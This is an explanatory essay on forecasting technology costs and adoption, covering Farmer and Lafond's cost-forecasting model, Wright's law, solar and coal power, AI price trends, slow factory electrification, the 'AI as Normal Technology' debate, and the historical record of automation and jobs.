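The drift μ is the technology's usual yearly change. The shocks are everything else, such as a shortage or a new factory process. In this model, a shock has a permanent effect. Suppose a shortage pushes a price 20% above its trend. A forecaster who fits a fixed trend line expects the price to return to that line, while one who uses the random walk expects it to fall at the usual rate from its new, higher level.

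They tested the model by making forecasts from past dates. For each technology, they took six years of costs, calculated the average yearly change, extended it by up to 20 years, and compared the result with the actual costs. They repeated this from every possible starting year, which gave 6,391 forecasts.

In the basic model, the expected squared error of a forecast is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. (With few data, a correction for the uncertainty about K makes it larger.) The term τ is there because each future year adds another shock. The term τ²/m comes from error in the estimated slope. If the slope is wrong by 1% a year, the forecast is off by about 5% after five years and 20% after twenty, and squaring that error gives τ². More data reduce this second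 term, but not the first.

With five yearly changes, a forecast five years ahead has an expected squared error of 5 + 25/5 = 10 times K². A forecast twenty years ahead has 20 + 400/5 = 100 times K². Quadrupling the horizon here makes the squared error ten times as large and the typical error about three times as large.

The errors grew with time as the formula predicts, but their squares were about twice as large as predicted. One likely reason is that shocks in neighbouring years resemble each other. When Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the model fitted well. In forecasts more than eleven years ahead, costs also tended to fall somewhat less than predicted, although few of the records were long enough to test this.

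The test was easier than real forecasting. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of the 66 technologies, including nuclear power and crude oil, because their complete records showed no significant improvement. A forecaster at the time would not have had the complete records and might have included some of these technologies. The test therefore shows how predictable costs are among technologies that kept improving, but not how often a promising trend fades.

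### Solar modules and coal power

A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in the money of 2013. By 2013 it cost $0.82. Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.10 and a typical shock of 0.15 from 33 yearly changes, and made a forecast for 2030, seventeen years ahead. The central estimate is

$0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 17) = about $0.15.

With their allowance for related shocks, the 95% range for the price runs from about 2 cents to a little over a dollar. They put the chance that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013 at about 5%. So even with one of the steadiest declines on record, they could be much more confident that the price would fall than about how far. By 2024, Chinese manufacturers were selling modules for around 10 cents a watt, which is below the central estimate for that year but within the range.

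Suppose a competitor costs a third as much as solar in 2013 and its cost does not change. The central estimate of solar's cost falls to that level by 2024. The competitor could therefore be the worse choice for a plant that has to run until 2050, even though it is much cheaper in 2013.

The price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, and after inflation it is roughly what it was in 1890. But electricity from coal became 90% cheaper between 1902 and 1970, falling from about 30 cents to 3 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2006 prices, according to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010). More than half of the fall came from power stations turning a larger share of the coal's energy into electricity. The earliest stations converted under 3%, and by the 1960s the average was above 30%.

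Then the decline stopped. Average efficiency levelled off, and the cost of building a station doubled between 1970 and 1987, partly because new laws required pollution controls. By 2006 the electricity cost nearly 5 cents. A forecaster in 1970 had 68 years of data, far more than anyone has for language models, but would have predicted 0.9 cents by extending the trend, less than a fifth of the actual cost.

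The forecaster could have foreseen that the cost of fuel would limit how cheap coal power could get. Fuel later made up about 40% of the cost of coal power, so at the same coal price and efficiency, the electricity could have become at most 60% cheaper, even if stations had cost nothing to build or run. Solar modules, which need no fuel, become 60% cheaper in about nine years.

### Cost and cumulative production

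Another law links cost to experience instead of time. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright reported that aircraft became cheaper to build by a constant percentage each time the total number ever built doubled. Written as a formula, Wright's law is

cost = cost of the first unit × (total produced so far)^ω

where ω is negative. François Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated ω at −0.38 for solar modules. Each doubling of cumulative production therefore multiplies the cost by 2^(−0.38), or 0.77, a fall of 23%. Textbook examples often give 20% as the normal figure, but in their data it ranged from 5% for wind turbines to 38% for computer memory chips and beyond.

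They tested Wright's law on 51 technologies in the same way as Farmer and Lafond had tested Moore's. Wright's law did only slightly better, even though its forecasts had the large advantage of using each industry's actual future production. The results were close because, if cumulative production grows at a steady rate r, Wright's law implies that cost changes at the steady rate ω × r, which is Moore's law. For solar modules, ω was −0.38 and r was 0.318, which gives a yearly change of −0.121, the same as the change measured directly from the prices.

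Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when production stops growing. At solar's growth rate, last year's output is about 27% of everything the industry has ever made. If output then stays at that level, cumulative production takes 3.7 years to double instead of 2.2, and the next doubling takes 7.4 years. Prices then fall more slowly under Wright's law, but continue to fall at the same rate under Moore's law. An S-curve in adoption can therefore slow the fall in costs, but only if production drives costs down.

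Lafond and colleagues point out that nobody has established that producing more of a technology makes it cheaper. Producers learn by producing, but customers also buy more when a price falls, and either effect would create the same correlation between production and price. A government that subsidises an industry to make its product cheaper is relying on the first explanation.

### Why some technologies improve faster than others

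Forecasters could choose an improvement rate for a new technology more sensibly if they knew why rates differ. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, list yearly performance improvements of 3% to 65%. They attribute the differences to how strongly a product's parts affect each other and how much engineers gain by changing the product's size.

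In 2011, McNerney, Farmer and two co-authors modelled how the parts of a technology interact. In their model, an engineer picks one component at random and redesigns it along with every component that depends on it. She keeps the new designs only if those components together cost less than before. Suppose every component has the same maximum cost and now costs 10% of it, and a new design is equally likely to cost any amount up to that maximum. If a component stands alone, one attempt in ten makes it cheaper. If two others have to be redesigned with it, all three together become cheaper in only about one attempt in 220.

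In the model, doubling the number of attempts to improve a product halves its cost in the long run if each part can be changed without affecting the others, and reduces it by about 21% if every change affects three parts. If the number of attempts grows with production, the model yields Wright's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles, and explains why that percentage varies between products.

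Basnet and Magee, citing the engineer Daniel Whitney, give a physical reason why chips can have more independent parts than engines. Chips mainly process information, which they can do with very little power, while engines and turbines have to carry a lot of power, which produces heat and other side effects that reach neighbouring parts. Chips also gain more from changes in size. Smaller transistors are faster, use less power and cost less to make. Doubling the size of a blast furnace cuts its cost by about 40%, but builders can't keep doubling it for long.

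In 2020 Charlie Wilson and colleagues reported in *Science* that energy technologies with small units tended to spread faster and become cheaper faster than those with large units. A factory makes millions of solar panels and can change the design after any batch. Engineers get few chances to apply what they learned from the last nuclear power station, because each one takes years to build and often has a design adapted to its site.

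If a technology depends on a commodity, as coal power depends on coal, the commodity's price limits how far the technology's cost can fall. That price has no long-term trend, so as other costs fall, the commodity makes up a growing share of the total and the decline slows.

### Where AI belongs

AI resembles the fast technologies in some of these respects and the slow ones in others. Copying a trained model costs almost nothing, and developers can test thousands of small changes on cheap versions. But training a leading model is expensive, and a company can do it only a few times a year. The data centres take years to plan and build and need their own power supply, which makes them more like power stations than solar panels.

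AI developers also depend on electricity, but Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that energy made up only 2 to 6% of the cost of developing a leading model, far below fuel's share of the cost of coal power. Better algorithms reduce the electricity needed for each task, whereas the efficiency of American coal plants has hardly improved since the 1960s. AI costs therefore still seem far above the floor set by electricity prices, although energy will matter more if chips and staff become cheaper relative to electricity.

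Estimates of how fast AI is becoming cheaper vary widely. In March 2025 Epoch AI found that the lowest price for achieving a given score on various tests had fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the test and the score, with a median of 50. Later that year Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT estimated a factor of 5 to 10 a year for leading models. If the trend continued for two years, a factor of 9 a year would make AI 81 times cheaper, while a factor of 900 would make it 810,000 times cheaper.

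The estimates differ partly because "the same performance" is hard to define. Farmer and Lafond had this problem with televisions, which improved so much that prices from different decades are not comparable. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word, but newer models often write many more tokens before they answer, so a lower price per token may not mean a lower price per answer. A cheap model may also match an older one on a test but do worse in ordinary use if its developers trained it on questions like those in the test. Prices also include profit margins, so a price war can look like technical progress.

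Researchers who try to isolate the contribution of better algorithms get lower figures. Gundlach's group removed the effects of cheaper hardware and, as far as possible, of competition, and estimated an improvement of about a factor of 3 a year. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a similar rate for training models rather than using them. It found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Even this rate is faster than that of DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in Farmer and Lafond's data.

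In another 2025 paper, Gundlach and colleagues question whether a single rate exists. The earlier estimate implied that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The group tested the main innovations of that period on small models and could account for less than a factor of 10. Most of the remaining gain appeared only in very large models and came chiefly from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If they are right, much of the progress in algorithms depended on companies spending more on computing each year, and it would slow down if that spending grew more slowly.

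### General patterns or specific knowledge

These differences suggest that forecasters need to know the particular technology, and some evidence indicates that such knowledge helps. In 2022 the software engineer Dan Luu reviewed well-known futurists' predictions whose dates had passed. He found that people who applied one big idea to every subject, such as the importance of Moore's law, mostly did badly. The more accurate forecasters tended to know their subject in detail and to examine their past mistakes.

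Luu's review is weak evidence, though. He chose the people himself and graded their predictions knowing who had made them, and many of the predictions were vague enough to be graded more than one way. Specialists may also do better because they make easier predictions, about the next few years in a field they know. The economist Bryan Caplan had one of the best records in the review. He wins bets largely by starting from base rates and betting against dramatic change, a general method that requires little technical knowledge.

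Farmer and Lafond provide a better defence of general patterns. Their method uses no engineering knowledge, and they accept that every technology has its own history. They divided each forecast error by the size of that technology's usual shocks, then adjusted for how far ahead the forecast was made. After these adjustments, the errors for transistors, chemicals and solar modules followed nearly the same distribution. Although the technologies improved at very different rates, forecasts about them became unreliable at a similar pace relative to their usual shocks.

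Someone forecasting the price of AI can use this even though no earlier technology has the right rate. They have to take the rate from AI's own record, but can use the other technologies to judge how much to trust it. A good deal of caution seems warranted, because in Farmer and Lafond's data the technologies that improved fastest also had the largest shocks. Suppose the price of a given AI performance has fallen tenfold a year, on average, over five yearly changes. The central forecast for the next three years is a thousandfold fall. If AI's shocks are as large relative to its rate as those of the other technologies, a range of one standard error either side runs from a 20-fold fall to one of nearly 50,000-fold. This calculation extends the relationship well beyond the rates in their data, and it assumes that AI keeps improving, as the 53 technologies in their test did.

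## Slow adoption of electricity and computers as a guide to AI

Firms may need years to make good use of AI, however cheap it becomes. The standard evidence is the electrification of American factories. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that people could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David answered in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that people in 1900 could have said the same about the dynamo, which generates electric current.

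### From one shaft to many motors

In a typical factory of the 1880s, a steam engine or water wheel turned a shaft under the ceiling. Belts ran from this shaft to smaller shafts on each floor, and from there to the machines. The blogger curious-abhinav explains in *AI’s three stage revolution* that the engine set the pace for every machine, and that the whole factory stopped if the engine failed. Long shafts lost power to friction, so builders stacked the machines on several floors close to the engine. Managers had to place each machine where a shaft could reach it, even when workers had to carry half-finished goods up and down stairs as a result. To use one lathe in the evening, they had to run the entire system.

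The first factory owners to electrify mostly replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved little besides some fuel. If power made up 3% of a factory's costs and the new motor cut that by a third, total costs would fall by 1%, and goods would still travel the same awkward route through the factory. Some owners then gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, which let them switch off part of the factory.

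The large gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and stop or move one without disturbing the others. Factories no longer had to support overhead shafts, so builders could make them light and single-storey, with cranes and skylights where the belts had been. Newport notes in *On the Dynamo and Email* that one motor per machine seems obvious in hindsight, yet firms took decades to adopt it.

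David's main explanation is that the old factories still worked. An owner whose mill would last another twenty years had little reason to abandon it, and putting small motors in the old building would have brought only part of the gain. Fast-growing industries such as tobacco, metal goods and electrical machinery switched first because they were building new plants anyway. Electricity was also expensive until about 1914–17, when utilities cut their prices relative to other goods.

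| Date | Electrification in the United States |
|---|---|
| 1882 | Thomas Edison opens a central power station in New York |
| 1899 | 3% of homes have electric light; motors provide under 5% of the power that drives factory machines |
| 1914–17 | Electricity becomes much cheaper, and power stations overtake factories' own generators |
| About 1920 | Motors provide just over half of factory power |
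| 1919–29 | Productivity growth in manufacturing is about 5 percentage points a year higher than in the previous decade |

David found that productivity accelerated more in industries that added more electric motors, and that the increase in motors statistically accounted for about half of the overall acceleration. Other changes may have contributed to that correlation. For example, labour became scarcer in the 1920s after Congress restricted immigration, which gave employers another reason to reorganise. Slow adoption also explains only part of the forty years, because engineers spent much of that time improving motors and power networks, which were far worse in 1882 than in 1920.

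In a longer version of the paper, David (1989) warned that the parallel between dynamos and computers has many limitations if taken literally. Still, the parallel did well as a forecast. From about 1995, US productivity growth rose from roughly 1.5% a year to nearly 3%. The economist Paul Krugman agrees that studying electrification helped economists predict this delayed payoff. But the boom was over by the mid-2000s, which he calls disappointingly early. He thinks that this boom and the great boom after the Second World War, which did not depend on radical new technologies, deserve as much weight as electrification.

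### The productivity J-curve

Firms' measured productivity can fall while they reorganise to use a new general-purpose technology. They have to train staff and redesign their processes, and national accounts include the cost of this work but mostly leave out the asset it creates. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021) call this pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips before it rises.

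Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit of goods a year. It moves ten of them from production to redesigning its processes around AI. Output falls to 90 units, so measured productivity falls by 10%, even though the ten are doing useful work. The next year they return to production, and thanks to the better processes the 100 workers make 115 units. Measured productivity rises by 28%, from 0.90 to 1.15 units per worker. If statisticians had counted the redesign as output worth ten units, they would have recorded no fall in the year of the redesign and a 15% rise the year after.

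Official figures understate productivity growth while investment in these hidden assets grows faster than the stock of them. Later the stock grows faster than the investment, and the figures overstate productivity growth because they leave out an input that firms are now using. After correcting for the hidden assets that went with computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that the level of US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figures showed.

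In 2025, Kristina McElheran and colleagues found a similar initial dip in productivity among American manufacturers that had adopted AI, mostly kinds older than today's language models. Firms that had adopted it earlier tended to do better later.

Because of the J-curve, weak productivity growth is poor evidence that AI will fail to raise productivity later. It is also poor evidence that AI will succeed, since a firm's productivity also dips when it spends a year on a useless reorganisation. Anyone who attributes disappointing figures to the J-curve should say in advance how long the dip will last, because otherwise no figures could count against that explanation.

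### Shorter delays for newer technologies

Electricity may be too slow a precedent for AI. In 2010 Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn published estimates of adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries, using data from 1820 to 2003. An adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a given country. The average was 45 years, but newer technologies had much shorter lags. The lag was over a century for steamships, about 50 years for electricity, about 14 for personal computers and less than 10 for the internet. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* also concludes that adoption has sped up, and that AI is spreading faster than most earlier technologies.

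Part of this trend may be an artefact of the data ending in 2003. A technology invented in 1990 can appear in the data only if its lag was 13 years or less, so technologies with longer lags are missing. The lag also measures when a country begins to use a technology, not how much it uses it. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted new technologies, but falling further behind in how intensively they used them. AI could also reach nearly every firm quickly but do little of the work there.

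### AI as a normal technology

The best-known application of this history to AI is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI will change society through the same slow process of adoption as other powerful technologies, including electricity and the internet, which they also call normal. Narayanan said he expected this to take decades in a 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*.

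The essay divides the path from the laboratory to the economy into stages, each with its own speed limits. Narayanan's slides give an example of each.

| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| New methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around the same popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | A system that can do a task may not do it reliably |
| Early adoption | People make simple apps with AI | Users need time to learn, and some errors are dangerous |
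| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

An AI system can be capable of a task without being reliable at it. If it gets each step right 95% of the time and never corrects its mistakes, it completes a 20-step task correctly only 36% of the time (0.95 to the power of 20). That success rate may be enough for an impressive demonstration, but few firms would let such a system pay their suppliers.

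Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety concerns limit how fast AI is adopted, and they draw on their earlier review of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most of these systems used statistical techniques that were decades old. A sepsis detection tool from the health-records company Epic looked accurate in the company's internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to test new tools slowly.

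Most of these limits lie outside the AI system, so a better model does not remove them. For this reason, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* tells readers not to find the thesis more convincing if OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them, or less convincing if there is a future breakthrough. This position is consistent, but it means only evidence about adoption and economic effects can test the thesis. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if they are wrong, they will probably be completely wrong.

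### The reply that AI bypasses institutions

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious adopters, while the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI spreads. It comes from the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. A hospital that bought a sepsis tool had to hold meetings, pay for its installation and train its doctors. A doctor who wants a chatbot's opinion on a treatment plan can type the plan in, often without the hospital's knowledge. The group thinks this is possible because language models are general enough, and in some ways similar enough to people, that a lawyer can consult one like a paralegal.

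In one survey, 76% of doctors reported using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide cites another, by the American Medical Association, in which most doctors used AI, but often for chores such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys almost certainly measured different behaviour, so a figure for "doctors who use AI" is of little use without the exact survey question.

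The AI Futures Project also objects to counting hours of use. It points out that people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and that an official could get a whole tariff policy from a chatbot in one session. This objection is fair for important decisions, but it applies less to routine office work, where AI can't save time during hours when nobody uses it.

Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, and the reason is disputed. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the delay to safety, because developers could expand road tests only gradually. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay came from AI needing far more data than people do, which better AI could overcome. But developers would still have to show that a car that learned in a day was safe. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in 2016 that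 a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. This would take 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, about 12.5 years. Regulators could accept weaker evidence, as they do for teenagers, but that would be a political decision rather than an improvement in AI.

The two sides also partly forecast different things. The scenario in *AI 2027* mainly requires AI companies, governments and armed forces to adopt AI quickly. AI companies face little regulation, know their own models well and already use them to speed up AI research. The AI Futures Project concedes that industrial uses face more barriers, especially where they require robots and refitted factories. Electrification is good evidence about how long thousands of ordinary firms take to reorganise, but much weaker evidence about what a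 few well-funded organisations can do with a new technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer the reply point by point because they felt it mostly did not address their argument. Their general answer is that making AI available is not the same as getting people to use it well, and that even self-improving AI would face the same external obstacles. They conceded in a footnote that self-improving AI would make their thesis more likely to be wrong. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, July 2026) gave this condition more prominence. Narayanan said that the framework was correct unless something like self-improving AI broke the pattern, though he still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

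### Which causes of the delay still apply

Forecasters can check which of the causes David gives for the delay in electrification also apply to AI, which most users reach through devices they already own.

Old equipment was the main obstacle to electrification, but it is only a small obstacle to using AI for most office work. A firm can start using a chatbot for about $20 per person a month without scrapping any equipment, because AI companies pay for the data centres. Some firms still run their payrolls or bank accounts on decades-old software, which can slow them down as old mills slowed electrification, though AI can help to replace it. Where AI needs robots, the cost of new equipment remains a serious obstacle.

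The infrastructure for delivering AI is mostly in place too. Factories had to wait for power stations and local networks, while AI companies can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people over the internet on the day they release it. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with the 1990s, when many people waited years for computers and dial-up connections to become affordable and meanwhile learned to use the internet at work or at a friend's house. Narayanan and Kapoor think instant access has sped up adoption only slightly, because people still have to work out what to use AI for. Firms also have to connect AI to their records, which may be confidential, on paper or spread over incompatible databases.

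Organisations need to reorganise to benefit from AI, much as they did with electricity and computers. According to the guide, AI rarely speeds up the part of a process that holds up the rest, because earlier software already delivered most of the easy gains. Suppose drafting documents takes 20% of the time a law firm spends on a case. If AI makes drafting instantaneous, each case still takes 80% as long, so the firm can handle at most 25% more cases. To gain more, it has to change the other 80%, some of which depends on courts and clients. AI can propose a better process, but it can't make two departments agree on which of them will lose its budget. American air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are well known.

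Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) discusses an argument from the trading firm Citadel Securities that AI's ability to improve itself will not necessarily make people adopt it faster. "Schumpeterian displacement", named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, means new firms driving out old ones. New firms have no old process to reorganise, so if those built around AI can win customers quickly, the economy could change faster than the average firm does. Electrification also began in industries that were building new plants, but those industries still took decades to electrify fully.

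A lack of skills is a weaker obstacle to adopting AI than it was to adopting electricity. Factory owners needed architects and engineers who could design an electrified factory, and few knew how. People can give AI instructions in ordinary language and ask it for help with using it. Learning to judge its answers takes longer, as lawyers have found after citing cases that a chatbot had invented. AI companies also still send staff to help customers with installation. OpenAI's engineers, for example, work with the tractor maker John Deere and with farmers on a system that recommends how to apply pesticides.

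Regulation helped electricity in some ways, since David links the spread of factory motors to the lower prices of regulated utilities. With AI, regulation mainly slows uses that could do serious harm, such as medical devices, whose trials may have to follow patients for years. It has much less effect on a doctor who privately asks a chatbot for advice.

AI adoption in offices should therefore take less time than factory electrification did, but David's history can't show how much less. The causes of the slow electrification overlapped, so nobody can work out how many of the forty years were due to old equipment and wiring. For example, an owner who was waiting for his mill to wear out would have waited just as long if electricity had been cheap from the start.

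### Fast use and slow effects

Individuals have adopted AI very quickly. OpenAI reported 200 million weekly ChatGPT users in August 2024, 800 million in October 2025 and more than 900 million in February 2026. The slowdown that Narayanan and Kapoor noticed after ChatGPT's first two months did not last. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62% of people surveyed in the United States in May 2026 said they used generative AI at work or in their personal lives. Such surveys may miss people who use AI inside other software without noticing.

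Firms are adopting AI more slowly. In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of firms using AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. If it keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, half of all firms will use AI by early 2031, a little over eight years after ChatGPT's release. Electric motors took about twenty years to go from under 5% of factory power to half. But this comparison makes AI adoption look faster than it is, because the Census figure includes firms that use AI only for occasional emails, while the figure for motors measures the share of factory power they supplied.

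Large companies are ahead in adopting AI, but they have gained less from it than their adoption figures might suggest. In McKinsey's survey of August 2026, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was 37%, roughly the same as the 39% in McKinsey's 2025 survey. AI's total effect may still have grown, because this share doesn't measure whether the effects increased at companies that already had them.

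A technology can spread quickly and still have a small economic effect, because the total gain depends on the share of workers who use it, the share of their hours they use it for, and the gain per hour, all multiplied together. Narayanan's figures for hours of use and productivity in the first years of ChatGPT imply that an hour of work with AI produces about a quarter more than an hour without it. Suppose 60% of workers use AI for 5% of their hours, with the same gain per hour. Output then rises by 0.60 × 0.05 × 0.25, or 0.75%. If those workers used AI for half their hours, output would rise by 7.5%, but a survey that counted only users would show no change.

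Even a large gain on one task may not reach the final product. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and their co-author Yang studied software development, where programmers adopted AI early. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that they found AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads. At the upper figure, programmers did about twice as much coding per release.

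Some of the extra code may have improved each release, which a count of releases doesn't measure. Programmers also have to review and test what AI writes, and users have limited time for new apps. If review and testing are the obstacle, releases should catch up with the growth in code as firms reorganise that work, much as factory output rose after owners rearranged their machines. But more code and more releases will do little to raise downloads if the obstacle is users' time.

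## Past automation as a guide to jobs

If AI lets people do the same work in fewer hours, their employers can produce more or employ fewer of them. David George and others who expect no lasting mass unemployment rely on the record of earlier machines, which is long and mostly reassuring. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) recalls some false alarms. English textile workers smashed stocking frames in 1811, John Maynard Keynes warned of technological unemployment in 1930, and American commissions debated automation as a threat to full employment in the mid-twentieth century.

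Farming employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs fewer than 2% today. Unemployment rose steeply in slumps, especially in the 1930s, but it did not keep rising over the long run. People in 1900 could have predicted many of the jobs that tractors would destroy, but hardly anyone could have predicted that farmers' great-grandchildren would work in software or medical imaging. The fact that nobody can list the jobs AI will create is therefore weak evidence that it will create none.

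Part of the adjustment came through shorter hours. American workers averaged roughly 3,000 hours a year in 1870 and average about 1,800 now. Teenagers also moved from work to school, and older people began to retire. Most people who wanted a job could eventually find one, but people now spend much less of their time working.

### New job titles

Supporters of this argument often add that about 60% of Americans work in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The figure is an estimate for 2018 and refers to job titles. The economist David Autor and three co-authors compiled it from the lists census staff use to classify people's descriptions of their work. Their *The race between automation and new work*, in Microeconomic Insights, puts the share slightly above 60%.

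The estimate of how many people do new work is based on the number of new job titles, not on a count of the people who held each title. For each broad occupation, the share of titles that had appeared since 1940 is applied to the workforce. If 30 of an occupation's 50 titles are new, 60% of its workers count as doing new work. The estimate is too high if old titles, such as "teacher", cover more people on average than new ones.

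A new job title in the census can also describe old work, because the Census Bureau adds a title only when enough people do the job. MIT News gives the examples of tattooers, added in 1950, and fingernail technicians, added in 2000.

Different measures of new work can show opposite trends. Esposito and Zhang report that in the data from Autor's group, the share of work in job titles added in the previous decade tripled from 3.8% in 1990 to 11.4% in 2000. The economist Jeffrey Lin, who compared the lists of titles in a different way, found that the share nearly halved, from 8.2% to 4.4%.

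*What makes new work different from more work?*, a newer MIT Stone Center paper by Autor's group, finds that 18% of US workers in 2011–2023 held jobs introduced since 1970. This is lower than the earlier 60% figure but doesn't contradict it, because the starting dates differ. The 18% figure is a better guide to how much new work appears within one person's career.

### The task model

New job titles show that work changed but don't explain why employment recovered. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the standard explanation in a series of papers, including one in 2019. They treat production as a list of tasks, each of which people or machines can do. Automation moves some tasks from people to machines, which they call displacement. It also makes products cheaper, so customers buy more or have money left for other things, which raises demand for people in the remaining tasks. New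 tasks then arise in which people have an advantage over machines, and they call this reinstatement.

An industry might have ten tasks with ten workers on each. If machines take over three tasks, 70 workers remain. The product then becomes cheaper and customers buy 20% more of it, so the seven remaining tasks need 12 workers each, or 84 in all. The larger industry also needs eight workers for each of two new tasks, such as maintaining the machines and adapting products to individual customers, which brings employment back to 100.

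Now change one assumption, and let machines do the two new tasks better and more cheaply than people.

| Stage | Workers if people do the new tasks | Workers if machines do the new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 100 |
| Machines take over three of ten tasks | 70 | 70 |
| Customers buy 20% more | 84 | 84 |
| Two new tasks appear | 100 | 84 |

Customers get at least as much in the second case, but 16 people have no job in the industry. If machines also took over the other seven tasks, even a tenfold rise in demand would create no jobs.

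Past machines, such as the loom and the tractor, did a narrow range of tasks, so new tasks went to people almost by default. AI developers are trying to build systems that can learn new tasks too. If they succeed, there is no precedent for what happens to jobs. If AI stays poor at some large group of tasks, such as those that need skilled hands, people can still move into that work, and the past remains a reasonable guide.

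The 16 workers could also compete by accepting lower pay. If a machine does an hour's worth of work for $5, an employer will hire an equally good worker at any hourly wage below $5. If computing power is scarce, its owners will use it where it earns most and leave less valuable tasks to people, even if machines could do them better. Economists call this comparative advantage. It is a good reason to expect that people will find work, but it sets no minimum on what they earn.

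Automation can also disappoint by lowering costs too little. Acemoglu and Restrepo call a technology "so-so" if, like automated customer service, it replaces workers without making the product much cheaper. If customers in the example had bought only 5% more, about 74 people would have worked on the old tasks instead of 84.

The balance between displacement and new tasks seems to have worsened well before ChatGPT. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that from 1947 to 1987, displacement reduced American labour demand by 0.48% a year and new tasks raised it by 0.47%. From 1987 to 2017, displacement reduced it by 0.70% a year and new tasks raised it by only 0.35%. Over those thirty years, the difference adds up to a fall of about 10% in labour demand, before counting the effect of higher productivity. They inferred these rates from changes in the share of each industry's income that went to workers,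 but that share can also change when unions weaken or a few firms come to dominate a market.

Autor and his co-authors compared the text of American patents from 1920 to 2018 with descriptions of occupations to separate inventions that could replace workers from inventions that made their work more valuable. New job titles appeared mainly where there were many inventions of the second kind. After 1980, inventions that replace workers reduced employment more strongly than before, while the benefit to employment from the second kind did not grow. The researchers tentatively conclude that automation may be outpacing inventions that make work more valuable.

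### Bank tellers

The rise in teller numbers after cash machines arrived is a popular example of how automation can create jobs. The economist James Bessen, who made the example famous, found that the average urban bank branch employed about 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004, because machines handed out the cash. Each branch cost less to run, so the number of urban branches rose by 43%. The remaining tellers spent more of their time selling loans and other services.

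On these figures, the new branches offset most but not all of the loss, since 13 × 1.43 is 18.6. Nationally, the number of tellers rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to 550,000 in 2010. Total employment grew by about 40% over those years, so tellers became a smaller share of the workforce. States and Congress were also lifting restrictions on where banks could open branches, which would have added branches even without cash machines.

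By 2023, after mobile banking had spread, only about 350,000 tellers were left, over a third fewer than in 2010. In the task model's terms, demand for branches no longer made up for the displacement of tellers by technology.

### Horses

In 1983 Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973, predicted that people would become less important in production, as horses had on farms after the tractor arrived. For most of the nineteenth century, new technology had increased the demand for horses. Railways carried more goods, and horses hauled them to and from the stations. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew about sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million. It peaked at over 26 million around 1920 and fell to about 3 million by 1960.

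No new tasks emerged for horses, because engines could do nearly everything that farmers and hauliers had used them for. Comparative advantage didn't protect horses either, because although a horse could still pull a plough in 1950, its work was worth less than its feed.

Critics of the comparison point out that people, unlike horses, own capital, vote and want services from other people. Owners of capital can earn an income from machines even if nobody employs them. But the richest tenth of American households own close to 90% of household-held shares, so most families could not live on what they own. Voters can tax the owners and share out the proceeds, or restrict automation in some trades. Ownership and voting affect whether people would have an income and some power, but neither is a reason to expect that they would have jobs.

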